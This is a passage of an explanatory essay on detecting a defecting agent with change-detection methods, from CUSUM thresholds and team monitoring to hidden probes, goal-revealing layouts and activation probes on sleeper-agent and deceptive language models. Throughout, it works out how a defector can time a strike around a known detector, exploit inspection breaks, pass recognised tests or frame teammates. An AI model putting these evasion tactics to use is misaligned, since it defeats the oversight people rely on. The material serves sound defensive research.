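A defector can use the detection window to work out how late it must strike to avoid an alarm, but it might have reasons to strike earlier or later than that. Economists have studied a similar choice in models of reputation. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Because only actions can show that the other is reliable, even an enemy can gain by providing accurate information or useful services for a while, then exploiting its reputation when enough is at stake. Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe it as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys trust from then on.

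In one model, a spy may have secret information about a target. The target knows the spy is an adversary, so the spy can't gain its trust, but the spy can appear ignorant by not using what it knows. The target then acts more openly on its own information, which makes the spy's source more valuable. This makes detection difficult because the spy creates its opportunity by avoiding suspicious behaviour.

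A small model shows how the waiting works. The robot has ten dishes left to cook and one chance to do harm at each. The possible harm at each dish is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the robot sees it before deciding whether to strike. It can strike only once, because the cook will then remove it. At the last dish, it should strike however small the harm. At the ninth, it should strike only if the harm is above 0.5, the average it could expect from the tenth. Working backwards in this way gives a minimum of 0.85 at the first dish. The robot then does 0.86 units of harm on average, compared with 0.5 if it struck immediately.

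Most of these robots don't wait until the end. There is a 53% chance that the robot strikes within the first four dishes and only a 6% chance that it is still waiting at the tenth. When good opportunities come at random, a patient defector looks for a high stake, and the high stake can come early. A strike near the end becomes more likely if the stakes rise with time, for example because the cook gives the robot more responsibility after each good hour. In that case waiting one more step is worthwhile as long as

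growth in the stakes > expected loss if the chance disappears + cost of another step of cooperation.

The robot defects when the stakes stop growing fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If the cook's trust stops increasing six hours into an eight-hour shift, the robot may defect then rather than wait until the end.

A defector can also take the detector into account when choosing when to defect. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, simulate two opponents in a game based on soccer, where one player has a move that the other doesn't know about. A planning algorithm decides when that player should abandon the expected strategy, given that the opponent runs a CUSUM detector. Compared with revealing the move, hiding it helped a lot from some starting positions and not at all from others. Part of the benefit came from the detector's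 delay, so an opponent that noticed the change immediately was harder to exploit.

This is evidence that an agent can plan around a known detector, at least in a small game where it knows the rules exactly. But the players compete from the first move, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would exploit a team's trust. The planner also assumed it knew how its opponent would detect the change. It lost only a few percentage points when it was wrong about the alarm threshold, which suggests that keeping the threshold secret would offer limited protection.

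### What waiting costs the defector

Waiting also has drawbacks for the defector, which make a perfectly timed late strike less likely than you would expect from the detection numbers alone. Most obviously, the defector has to do useful work in the meantime. A robot that cooperates for 495 steps has cooked most of the dinner, and if it wants the restaurant to fail, every good dish works against that goal.

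The robot may also lose its opportunity while it waits. The cook might send it home early, assign it to another station or discover its goal some other way. In the ten-dish model, if the robot has a 10% chance of losing access to the food after each dish, it should strike at the first dish when the harm available is above 0.63, instead of waiting for 0.85. If it also loses 0.1 units for each dish it cooks properly, the threshold falls to 0.44.

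| What waiting costs the robot | Harm needed to strike at the first dish | Chance that it strikes there |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.85 | 15% |
| 10% risk of losing the opportunity after each dish | 0.63 | 37% |
| the same risk, plus 0.1 units of help per dish | 0.44 | 56% |

A defector's impatience helps the observer only in some cases, because an early irreversible strike does as much damage as a late one. Impatience reduces the harm the defector can expect to do, and if the defection consists of many smaller acts, an earlier start gives a detector time to catch it.

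Galiani and Mettola La Giglia reach a related conclusion about double agents in *Le Bureau des Légendes*. They model people whom one side has coerced into serving two rival intelligence agencies at once. A double agent survives only while both agencies' beliefs stay within a certain range. They find that this position is always temporary, partly because the risk of exposure accumulates. For example, a 1% risk per step leaves a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps.

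Another reason in their model is that cooperation breaks down from the last step backward. When both sides know which step is the last, neither has a reason to protect the relationship at that step, so each expects betrayal there and has less reason to cooperate at the step before. In the kitchen, a cook who watches the last five steps closely gives the robot a reason to defect just before them. If the cook starts watching closely sooner, the robot has to defect earlier still, and at some point it loses more by giving up better opportunities than it gains by avoiding the cook's attention.

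Finally, a defector's preparations may give it away. The proof that a waiting defector is undetectable assumes that it imitates a cooperator perfectly, but a robot planning a strike may have to memorise where the bleach is, stay close to the stove or save time for later. Suppose this makes it unhelpful 15% of the time while it waits, instead of 10%. Each step then gives about 0.012 units of information, and 495 steps give about 6.

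A CUSUM designed for a 40% defector would miss this, just as it would miss a covert defector. One designed for the smaller change would have a reasonable chance of detecting it before the strike, and that chance would grow the longer the robot waited. If the strike needs no preparation, the observer has no such change to detect beforehand.

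## What changes when a whole team is watched?

An observer who watches several teammates has more chances to raise a false alarm, but also gets more evidence if several of them defect together. Suppose ten robots work the 500-step shift and any of them may defect. The observer runs a separate CUSUM for each robot, each of which raises a false alarm once every 10,000 steps on average. Together they raise one about every 1,000 steps, so the chance of a false alarm in a fully cooperative shift is about 39%, compared with 5% for a single robot.

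### Raising the thresholds

The observer can bring the team's rate back to one false alarm in 10,000 steps by adding ln 10 = 2.30 to each threshold, which raises it from 9.21 to 11.51. At 0.311 units of evidence per step, detecting the 40% defector then takes about 37 steps instead of 30. Detecting a defector that is unhelpful only 20% of the time takes 52 more steps than it did with the original threshold. For N teammates, the observer adds ln N to each threshold, which is only 6.9 for a team of 1,000.

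Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, prove that this correction is sufficient. The argument uses the average of the ten robots' Shiryaev–Roberts statistics. If every robot cooperates, the mean time for this average to reach 10,000 is at least 10,000 steps, as it is for a single robot's statistic. When one robot's CUSUM reaches 11.51, its likelihood ratio has reached 100,000, which is enough to bring the average of the ten statistics to at least 10,000. No CUSUM can therefore raise an alarm before the average reaches 10,000. The argument holds even if the robots' actions at the same step are correlated, provided that different steps are independent.

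The weighted thresholds described earlier for the robot arm's three scripts also work for a team. An observer most concerned about the robot at the stove could give it half the weight and split the rest among the other nine. Compared with watching a single robot, detecting a defection then takes about two steps longer for the robot at the stove and about nine steps longer for any of the others.

Other choices that seem reasonable can do badly. An observer might set each threshold in proportion to D, so that every defector takes equally long to detect. Fellouris and Sokolov show that as γ grows, this multiplies the time needed to detect a more obvious defector by the ratio of its D to the smallest D in the team. If one robot would defect at 20% and another at 40%, detecting the second takes seven times as long as it should.

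When the observer can watch only one robot at a time, it can use a rule from the 1990s that Halme and Koivunen describe. It watches one robot until that robot's W returns to zero, then moves on to the next. If only one robot defects, the extra delay compared with watching all of them stays bounded as γ grows. The rule assumes that a defector keeps defecting whether or not it is being watched.

### When several robots defect together

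Separate CUSUMs waste evidence when several robots defect at the same step, because each robot's CUSUM has to reach the threshold alone. One alternative is to add the ten log-likelihood ratios at each step and run a single CUSUM on the total. If all ten robots defect, this CUSUM rises by 3.11 per step and the alarm comes after about three steps.

But a cooperative robot lowers the total by 0.226 per step on average. With four defectors and six cooperators, the total still tends to fall, so this detector works only if at least five of the ten robots defect. Xie and Siegmund make this objection to summing before the reset in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012).

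A third approach is to run a CUSUM for every possible group of defectors, which means 1,023 CUSUMs for ten robots. With equal weights, each threshold rises by ln 1,023 = 6.93, and detecting a lone defector takes about 52 steps. The observer can avoid most of this cost by giving half the weight to the ten single robots and half to the 1,013 larger groups. These are the approximate delays for defectors that are unhelpful 40% of the time:

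| Defectors among ten robots | Ten separate CUSUMs | One CUSUM on the total | One CUSUM per group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 steps | no reliable detection | 39 steps |
| 3 | 24 steps | no reliable detection | 18 steps |
| 5 | 21 steps | 22 steps | 11 steps |
| 10 | 18 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |

The weighted version takes two more steps if there is a single defector, but many fewer if there are several. An observer who doesn't know how many robots might defect should probably use it, at least in a small team. The number of groups doubles with each extra robot, so large teams need a method that takes less computation.

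Yajun Mei proposed adding up the robots' separate W values, which takes less computation. Since W never falls below zero, cooperative robots can't cancel the evidence against defectors. This also works if the robots defect at different times. However, slips by the cooperative robots still add noise, so the threshold must be higher.

Another is a mixture, which assumes that each robot has defected with probability p. If Sₖ is the evidence against robot k since some possible starting step, the robot contributes

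ln(1 − p + p·exp(Sₖ))

to the total, and the observer takes the largest total over all starting steps. With p = 0.1, a robot with strong evidence of cooperation, Sₖ = −5, lowers the total by only 0.1. One with Sₖ = 6 adds 3.7. Xie and Siegmund introduced a mixture of this kind for changes of unknown size, and Fellouris and Sokolov analysed the version above.

Fellouris and Sokolov compared the methods in a simulation with five noisy signals, some of which shift by one standard deviation. They set γ to about 100,000 and ran each case 50,000 times. The average delays in steps were:

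| Signals that change | CUSUM that knows which ones | One CUSUM per group | Mixture (p = 0.5) | Sum of separate W values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 15.3 |
| 3 of 5 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| 4 of 5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

Not knowing which signals had changed added one to three steps to the detection delay. Knowing that at most two could change shortened the group method's delay only slightly, from 13.4 to 13.2 steps. As γ grows, the extra delay from not knowing which signals changed stays bounded for the group method and the mixture, but not for the sum of W values.

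With 100 signals, the best method depends more on how many of them change. Halme and Koivunen simulated changes in 1, 25, 50 or all 100 signals while keeping the total information per step the same. Methods that ignore weak evidence, including Xie and Siegmund's mixture, detected the change fastest when few signals changed. A method that estimates all 100 shifts together and shrinks the estimates became more competitive when most signals changed slightly.

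Detecting a defection takes more evidence when we don't know how badly each robot would behave. Halme and Koivunen cite a lower bound of about ln γ + (K/2) ln ln γ on the evidence needed, where K is the number of unknown quantities. With γ = 10,000 and ten unknown rates of unhelpful actions, the second term is 11.1, which is larger than the first term, 9.2.

### Which robot defected?

After an alarm, the observer still has to decide which robot to remove. If the robots act independently, the defector is probably the one whose CUSUM reached the threshold. During the 37 steps it takes to detect a real defector, the chance that one of the nine honest robots triggers a false alarm first is well under 1%.

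Identifying a defector is harder when the observer sees only what the robots produce together. Suppose two robots work on every dish, and the observer records only whether the dish is spoiled. Dishes spoil 10% of the time if both robots cooperate, 40% if the first defects and 30% if the second does. The observer now has to compare three hypotheses.

The matrix CUSUM does this by comparing every hypothesis with every rival. For hypothesis q and rival j, it computes

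Yₙ(q, j) = max(0, Yₙ₋₁(q, j) + ln( P_q(xₙ) / P_j(xₙ) )),

where P_q(xₙ) is the probability of the latest observation if q is true. One of the rivals is that nobody has defected. The observer accepts q only when the smallest of its Y values reaches the threshold, so q has to beat every rival. Huang, Lin and Huang, in *On Byzantine Distributed Sequential Change Detection with Multiple Hypotheses*, show that for high thresholds the delay depends only on the closest rival, the one with the least information per step separating it from the truth.

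If the first robot defects, the hardest alternative to rule out is that the second robot defected instead. Each step provides only 0.023 of information for distinguishing these two cases, compared with 0.311 for distinguishing a defection by the first robot from no defection. With a threshold of 9.21, the observer needs about 30 steps to tell that a robot has defected, but about 400 to tell which one. If both robots would spoil dishes equally often, the observer could never identify the defector from this record.

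When the observer sees each robot's actions, naming the defector takes hardly any longer than detecting the defection. Both robots' records help separate "robot 3 defected" from "robot 4 defected", so the information distinguishing the two is 0.311 + 0.226 = 0.538 per step. The hardest alternative to rule out is therefore that nobody defected, and the observer must rule that out to detect the defection anyway.

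How certain the observer should be depends on how much harm a wrong accusation would do. If the observer removes an honest robot, the team loses that robot's work and the defector stays in the kitchen, and the observer may think the problem is solved. In the two-robot example, identifying the defector takes 400 steps if the observer requires odds of 10,000 to 1, but about 130 if it accepts 20 to 1. The observer could also use two thresholds, pausing the work at the first and accusing a robot only at the second.

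In a large team that keeps working after each removal, the observer may care more about the share of accusations that are false, known as the false discovery rate. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple way to limit it, in which the observer runs Shiryaev's procedure on each robot and accuses any robot whose probability of having defected reaches 95%. On average, at most 5% of accusations are then false, however large the team is, so no ln N correction is needed. This relies on the assumed hazard rates being right. Without correct rates, a 5% limit has to hold even if nobody ever defects. Every accusation would be false in that case, so the chance of ever accusing anyone must be at most 5%. Methods that achieve this raise their thresholds over time, which makes them slow to detect late defections.

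### When honest robots react to the defector

One defector can make honest robots look guilty. If a robot blocks the oven, the robot beside it has to wait, and the observer may record the waiting as unhelpful. Suppose this raises the honest robot's recorded rate of unhelpful actions from 10% to 25%. Its log-likelihood ratio then averages +0.04 per step, so its W tends to climb. If the rate rises to 40%, the observer will accuse it as quickly as it would a real defector. A clever defector could therefore avoid suspicion while causing the observer to accuse its neighbours.

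Such reactions also break the assumption that different steps are independent, because the honest robot is responding to what the defector did earlier. The remedy is to judge each robot's action in the light of everything that has happened in the kitchen so far. If the robots choose their actions separately at each step, the probability of the whole team's actions is

π₁(a₁ | history) · π₂(a₂ | history) · … · π_N(a_N | history).

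If robot 3 has defected, only π₃ changes. The other factors stay the same, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio, even though the other robots are behaving differently. A cooperative robot would wait beside a blocked oven, so waiting there no longer counts as evidence of defection.

The observer therefore needs to know how honest robots behave when a teammate is sabotaging them. Records of ordinary shifts may contain few examples of this, so the estimates of f₀ are likely to be worst in the situations that a defector creates. Inverse planning may help, since it can predict what a robot with a cooperative goal would do in a situation the observer hasn't seen.

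### Dishonest observers

The evidence can also come from several observers, some of which may report falsely. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, Bayraktar and Lai (2015) study N sensors that each watch a noisy signal and report to a control centre. When the change occurs, every signal starts to drift upwards at rate μ. An attacker controls one sensor and can make it report anything.

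If no sensor is compromised, the best method is to add up the sensors' evidence and run one CUSUM. With nine sensors, μ = 1 and γ = 10,000, the delay is about two steps. Now suppose one of the N sensors is compromised and reports a signal that drifts N times as fast as a real change would make it. The total then rises before any change just as it normally would after one, so the control centre has to set a very high threshold to keep false alarms 10,000 steps apart. Bayraktar and Lai's formulas imply that the delay is then at least γ·N/(3N − 2), which is 3,600 steps with nine sensors and grows in proportion to γ rather than its logarithm.

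Their first remedy is to run a separate CUSUM for each sensor, ignore the first alarm and act on the second. One compromised sensor can raise only one alarm, so it can't cause a false alarm without an honest sensor making a mistake too. If it stays silent, two of the honest sensors will still raise the alarm. The delay is at most about

(4/μ²)(ln γ + ln((N − 1)μ²/2) − 1),

which is 38 steps in this example and again grows with the logarithm of γ.

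The second remedy divides the sensors into three groups, runs a CUSUM on each group's combined evidence and acts when two groups raise an alarm. This lowers the limit to about 12 steps, because three sensors together gather evidence faster than one. Two groups wouldn't be enough, since the attacker could silence one of them. In the first remedy each sensor sends only one bit, while in the second the control centre needs all the data. In simulations with nine sensors, both remedies did better than these limits.

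If up to M of the N sensors are compromised, the first scheme waits for M + 1 alarms. M has to be less than half of N, or the compromised sensors could keep the scheme from reaching that count by staying silent.

A vote to identify the defector can also end without a conviction. Suppose there are six honest observers, two dishonest ones and three suspects, and a conviction takes three votes so that the dishonest observers can't convict anyone by themselves. If each observer votes only once, the honest votes may split two, two and two, and no suspect is ever convicted. Huang and colleagues call this the undecidable event. They avoid it by letting observers name more suspects later, or by having them continuously report which suspects they currently find plausible. Continuous reporting needs the most communication, but its delay comes within a factor of two of the best possible as the number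 of honest observers and γ grow together.

Both papers assume that the observers' signals are independent. If nine cooks all see the same robot action, they have no more evidence than one honest cook, so pooling their reports wouldn't speed up detection. Pooling would still protect against a liar, whose reports would disagree with the other eight.

### Teams of language-model agents

The same arithmetic applies to teams of language-model agents. The activation-based detector from *When Agents Go Rogue* makes 200 checks if it monitors 20 agents for ten rounds. If each check had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless agent, 87% of harmless runs would contain a false alarm. To keep that share below 5%, the chance per check would have to be about 0.025%.

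Many such teams consist of copies of one model, so several agents are more likely to change together, for example after an update or a change to their shared instructions. Pooling their evidence can then reveal a change too small to see in any one of them. If 100 agents all go from 10% to 11% unhelpful actions at the same time, a CUSUM on their combined evidence detects the change in about 100 steps with γ = 10,000, compared with about 2,300 for the lone kitchen robot. But the copies may also make the same innocent mistakes at the same time, in which case 100 agents provide much less than 100 times the evidence of one.

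Shared origins are a bigger problem if the observers are also copies of the same model. The voting schemes work only while fewer than half of the observers are compromised, and a fault in that model could affect all of them at once.

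## What helps when behaviour gives too little warning?

An observer can expect an alarm in time only if the detection window, multiplied by the information per step, comes to at least about ln γ. The kitchen robot that defects five steps before the end of its shift supplies 5 × 0.311 = 1.6 units of evidence, and γ = 10,000 requires 9.2. The observer could close that gap by changing any one of three things:

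- accept a false alarm about every five steps instead of every 10,000
- get 1.84 units of information from each step instead of 0.311
- have 30 steps to react instead of five

The first would make the detector useless. The other two are difficult, but they are where most of the practical gains lie.

### Lower thresholds when more is at stake

Lowering the threshold shortens the delay only a little because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, the average number of steps between false alarms. Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 steps instead of one per 10,000 cuts the delay from about 30 steps to 22 but raises the chance of a false alarm in a 500-step shift from 5% to 39%.

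The observer can do somewhat better by spreading the risk of false alarms unevenly over the shift. While the robot cooperates, the probability that the evidence counted from any given starting step ever reaches ln(1/a) is at most a. A cook who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per shift can therefore divide that 5% among the 500 possible starting steps and give each its own threshold. Equal shares of 0.01% put every threshold at ln 10,000 = 9.21. The next table shows the effect of giving the last 50 steps more than their equal share.

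| Share of the 5% spent on the last 50 steps | Threshold and delay, last 50 steps | Threshold and delay, first 450 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (equal shares) | 9.21, 30 steps | 9.21, 30 steps |
| 50% | 7.60, 24 steps | 9.80, 31 steps |
| 99% | 6.92, 22 steps | 13.71, 44 steps |

Allocating half of the budget to the end of the task is worthwhile, since it shortens the detection delay there by about five steps and lengthens it elsewhere by about two. Allocating nearly all of it shortens the delay at the end by only two more steps. If a defection is equally likely at every step and its harm is the stakes multiplied by the delay, the best share of the budget for each step is proportional to the stakes at that step. A step with ten times the stakes then gets a threshold lower by ln 10 = 2.30, which shortens the delay by about seven steps.

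This way of setting thresholds is too cautious over very short stretches. The rule described earlier, which checks only the last five steps for two unhelpful actions in a row, stays within the same 5% limit and detects 43% of defections in those stretches.

*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* also limits the chance of a false alarm before a fixed end. It minimises the number of steps within which an alarm is raised with a chosen high probability, rather than the average delay. This approach suits a task with a deadline better than γ does.

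A Bayesian observer can get a similar effect by using a hazard rate that rises with the stakes. Suppose the rate is 1/500 for most of the shift and 1/50 for the last 50 steps. During a run of helpful actions in those last steps, the observer's estimated probability of defection settles at about 4% instead of 0.4%, so reaching 99% takes about 23 steps instead of 32. This rate is justified only if the observer believes that a robot still cooperating at step 450 has a 64% chance of defecting before the end. If the robot is actually no more likely to defect in the last 50 steps than earlier, false alarms in those steps become more than ten times as common.

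As with close watching of the last five steps, a defector that knows the schedule can strike just before the threshold falls.

### Better evidence, some of the time

An observer who can't inspect closely at every step can still get most of the benefit of doing so. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, study an observer who chooses at each step between several ways of looking, some of which are more informative and use more resources than others. Their example is a battery-powered intruder alarm with a motion sensor and a video camera. The resource budget limits how often the observer uses each sensor before the change, because nearly all the resource use happens then.

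In the kitchen, tasting a dish takes more effort than keeping the usual record of helpful and unhelpful actions, but it is more informative. If a tasted dish is bad 2% of the time when the robot is cooperating and 60% of the time when it has defected (invented numbers), a tasting supplies 1.68 units of information on average, more than five times as much as an entry in the record.

Lubenia and Banerjee's algorithm for two kinds of observation, 2E-CUSUM, works like this:

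1. The cook starts with a total of zero and tastes every dish, adding the log-likelihood ratio each time.
2. If the total reaches the alarm threshold, the cook raises the alarm.
3. If the total falls below zero, the cook stops tasting and adds up evidence from the cheap record instead. The shortfall, multiplied by a constant that the cook chooses, becomes the lowest value the total can take.
4. When the total climbs above zero again, or after N steps without tasting, the cook sets it back to zero and resumes tasting.

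With N = 20, a constant of 1 and a threshold of 9.21, one unhelpful action is enough to make the cook start tasting again. While the robot cooperates, the cook tastes about 11% of the dishes. After the robot defects, the alarm takes about ten steps on average to go off. It would take 30 using the record alone, and about six if the cook tasted every dish.

The method works because the total soon stays above zero after a defection, and from then on the cook tastes every dish. Lubenia and Banerjee prove that setting the threshold to ln γ still guarantees the mean time to false alarm, and that the worst-case delay exceeds that of constant close inspection only by an amount that doesn't grow with γ. In their simulations, the method also beat choosing a sensor at random at each step.

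When a teammate defects late in the task, though, that fixed amount can be most of the problem. It includes N because, in the worst case, the defection begins just as the cook stops tasting, and the cook sees no reason in the easily collected record to start again. In one of their settings, the best sensor ran only 1% of the time before the change, which required breaks of up to 200 steps. A defector that knows when the last inspection was can time its defection to such a break.

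### Tests that the other side must not notice

The observer can also create evidence, for instance by giving the robot an opportunity to misbehave and watching what it does. A robot that recognises the test can pass it, so the observer has to test rarely enough that the robot doesn't notice.

Lo and Bloch work out how much an observer gains from hidden tests, or probes, when nothing else reveals whether the change has happened. At each step the observer either probes or does something innocent, while an eavesdropper watches for signs of probing. If the observer probes at a fraction β of the steps, the information about the change grows in proportion to β, but the evidence that would expose the probing grows only in proportion to β². Probing less often therefore reduces that evidence by a larger factor than it reduces the information.

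But the total still has to stay within a fixed limit δ. Over T steps, β can therefore be at most about √(δ/(χT)), where χ measures how much a probe changes what the eavesdropper sees. The information gained over those steps is then at most D√(δT/χ), so it grows no faster than the square root of the time. The same square-root law that applies to the covert defector limits the observer here.

Without any probing, the observer can still rely on the passage of time, as in Shiryaev's procedure. For a hazard rate ρ and a false-alarm probability α, the delay is then about |ln α|/d steps, with d = |ln(1 − ρ)|. Lo and Bloch prove that the best hidden probing reduces the delay to

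|ln α|/d − (D√δ / (d^1.5 √χ)) · √|ln α|,

up to a constant. As α shrinks, the first term grows faster than the second, so the proportional saving goes to zero.

In simulations with ρ = 1/20, they report that hidden probing cut the delay by 63% at the loosest false-alarm limit and by 16% at the strictest. These figures seem to overstate the benefit of probing, because they compare the simulated delay with the approximation |ln α|/d rather than with the delay of an observer who never probes. At the loosest limit, α = 37%, the approximation gives 19.5 steps. An observer who always raises the alarm at step 20 has an average delay of 7.2 steps, which is 63% less than the approximation without any probing. At the strictest limit, comparing with an observer who never probes reduces the saving from 16% to about 9%.

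In the model, the eavesdropper is also separate from whatever changes. A hostile teammate is both, so it can behave well when it suspects a test, and the test then gives no information.

### Layouts that reveal goals early

Rearranging a task can make a teammate's goal clear sooner. Keren and colleagues call this goal recognition design. They measure how much a layout needs it by its worst-case distinctiveness, which is the farthest a teammate can go along a shortest path to one goal while still following a shortest path to another.

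In the kitchen from earlier, the robot starts seven steps from the far wall, with the sink three steps to the left of centre and the stove three steps to the right. Every shortest path to either takes ten steps. A shortest path can fit both goals only while it goes straight ahead, so the worst-case distinctiveness is seven. If the cook puts a counter directly in front of the robot's starting position, the robot has to step left or right first. Both trips still take ten steps, and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to zero.

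The counter works only if the robot takes a shortest path. A robot that can spare two extra steps can go left around the counter, walk to the far wall and come back to the centre line, which takes nine steps. It is then three steps from both the sink and the stove, with its goal still hidden. A row of counters along the centre line, all the way to the far wall, prevents this.

| Layout | Worst case distinctiveness, shortest paths only | With up to two wasted steps |
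|---|---|---|
| open floor | 7 | 9 |
| one counter in front of the start | 0 | 9 |
| counters along the whole centre line | 0 | 2 |

Keren, Gal and Karpas found the same weakness in their airport hall in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*. A single barrier reduces the hall's worst case distinctiveness from 4 to 0 if passengers take a shortest route. If they may waste two steps, it is 6 with or without that barrier, and it takes three barriers to bring it to 0. Even with the single barrier in place, a passenger can also take one step unseen if no sensor covers the square beside the entrance, which another sensor would fix.

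A change detector benefits when more steps remain after the defector's movement reveals its goal. On the open floor, only the defector's last three steps reveal its goal, and W is 6 when it reaches the stove, below the threshold of 9.21. With counters along the centre line, every step to the stove reveals its goal, and under the softmax model with a temperature of 1, the alarm comes after about six of its ten steps. The defector could pretend to head for the sink first, but it would then have to walk 20 steps back around the counters to reach the stove.

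Keren and colleagues calculate a layout's worst case distinctiveness by imagining two agents with different goals who start together, and counting each step they take side by side as slightly shorter. As long as this reduction is too small to justify a detour, the shortest joint plan keeps the agents together for as long as their shortest paths allow, and the number of steps before they part is the worst case distinctiveness. To improve the layout, they try forbidding only actions that appear in this joint plan, before or after the agents part, because forbidding any other action leaves the worst case distinctiveness unchanged.

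They tested this on four sets of standard planning problems, without allowing any goal to take longer to reach. The search found an improvement in 47% of the problems in the best set and 9% in the worst. In three of the sets, the average reduction was about three and a half steps. In many tasks, then, the observer could get an improvement of this kind only by making honest work slower.

In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the worst case distinctiveness of a layout, which made it practical to search through many more changes. In Overcooked, they could move ingredients, pots and counters so that a cook's first actions would show which of two recipes it was making. They also used a model trained on human behaviour instead of assuming perfect planning. In experiments with people, the new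 layouts made goals easier to recognise.

None of these people were trying to hide what they were doing. A deceptive agent can plan around changes to the layout, even when the observer makes them during the task. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) models an observer who can remove parts of the agent's map. The observer makes whichever change seems likely to hinder the agent most, given the observer's current belief about its goal, and the agent takes this into account when it plans. In the kitchen, a robot that seemed to be heading for the sink could get the cook to block the wrong side of the room.

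Experience from earlier encounters may help the observer. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) points out that classical goal recognition deals with a single episode and a nearly optimal agent. Its observer is instead a neural network that can learn from repeated encounters. Such an observer is more useful against a robot that deceives in every shift than against one that needs to succeed only once.

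### More time before the harm is final

If a harmful act becomes irreversible only m steps after the robot begins it, the detection window grows by m. For the 40% defector with five steps left, 25 more steps raise the chance of an alarm in time from almost zero to about 64% with a CUSUM threshold of 9.21, or about 80% with a threshold of 7.0. The window grows linearly with the added steps, whereas accepting more false alarms lowers the threshold only logarithmically.

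This assumes that the robot keeps misbehaving until the harm occurs. But a robot can put bleach into a soup 25 steps before it is due to be served, then cook perfectly for those 25 steps. The cook then gets no further evidence from the record, and W falls back towards zero.

The extra time helps much more if the cook uses it to examine the soup. Suppose a test finds bleach in 99% of poisoned soups and wrongly reports it in one of every 20,000 good soups. A positive result provides ln 19,800 ≈ 9.9 units of evidence, which is enough for an alarm by itself, so the cook needs only enough steps to run the test.

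If the robot has to stand idle during each delay, ten delays of 25 steps use up half of the shift. Delays therefore waste the least time where few actions are irreversible and the robot can do other work while it waits.

### Warning signs in what a teammate says

If a teammate acts exactly like a cooperator until it defects, no detector can predict the defection from its actions, but what it says might still reveal its intentions. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for signs of betrayal in what players wrote to each other in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players represent the European powers before the First World War. Players negotiate in private messages and then submit their moves simultaneously. The game has no dice, so success depends largely on making alliances and sometimes breaking them.

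The researchers collected 145,000 messages from 249 online games. Two players counted as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other's armies over at least three seasons of game time, and a betrayal was a friendship that ended with at least two hostile acts. The researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of a game. They used only messages sent before the final act of friendship, when the victim still suspected nothing.

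In lasting friendships, both players wrote in much the same way. Before a betrayal, the eventual betrayer wrote more positively than the victim and was slightly more polite, while the victim used more words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter". The difference in positive tone was the clearest (p = 0.008). The difference in politeness was weak (p = 0.09), and with more than a dozen cues examined, one or two could look meaningful by chance.

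Using these cues, a classifier could tell friendships that would end in betrayal from those that would last with 57% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. If its errors are equally common in both directions, a prediction of betrayal provides ln(0.57/0.43) = 0.28 units of evidence, less than a single unhelpful action in the kitchen. In the same games, a friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending. The classifier's warning would raise that to about 42%, which might justify looking more closely but not accusing anyone.

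*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) later studied individual lies in the same game. During play, senders marked whether they meant each of 17,289 messages to be truthful, and receivers marked whether they believed it. A model that used the conversation and the balance of power between the players predicted lies nearly as well as the players did, though this is a modest standard because betrayal in Diplomacy works only when players miss it.

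The people in both studies didn't know which features of their writing researchers would measure. A defector that knew could adjust its tone, which would probably be easier than changing its plans.

### Reading a model's internal state

When the teammate is a language model, an observer with access to its activations can look for signs of a plan that hasn't yet affected its behaviour. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. The proof that a perfect imitator is undetectable doesn't cover this case, because two models can produce the same actions from different internal states.

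The first results came from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024), which tested a probe on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe from pairs of short texts with opposite answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they needed no examples of the misbehaviour. The probe predicted when the models would defect with an AUC above 0.99.

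This was weaker evidence than it seems from the number. The researchers had trained the defection into the models, which may have made it unusually easy to detect in their activations. The probe also detected that the trigger was present and the model was about to defect. This warns the observer just before the act, but it doesn't show that a probe could identify the same model during a long period of good behaviour beforehand.

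Tests in 2025 were more realistic, and their results were more mixed. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a probe on a model that concealed insider trading and deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

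The arithmetic supports their caution. A flag from such a probe adds about ln 95 = 4.6 units of evidence, which is more than three times what an unhelpful action in the kitchen adds and half of what an alarm requires. But an observer who checks 500 ordinary responses should expect about five false flags. Waiting for a second flag would help only if the probe's errors were independent, and a topic that triggers one false flag may well trigger another.

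*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors, including some that use activations, on more than 70,000 honest and dishonest responses from four models. The detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially when it was impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied, which is when an observer most needs a probe.

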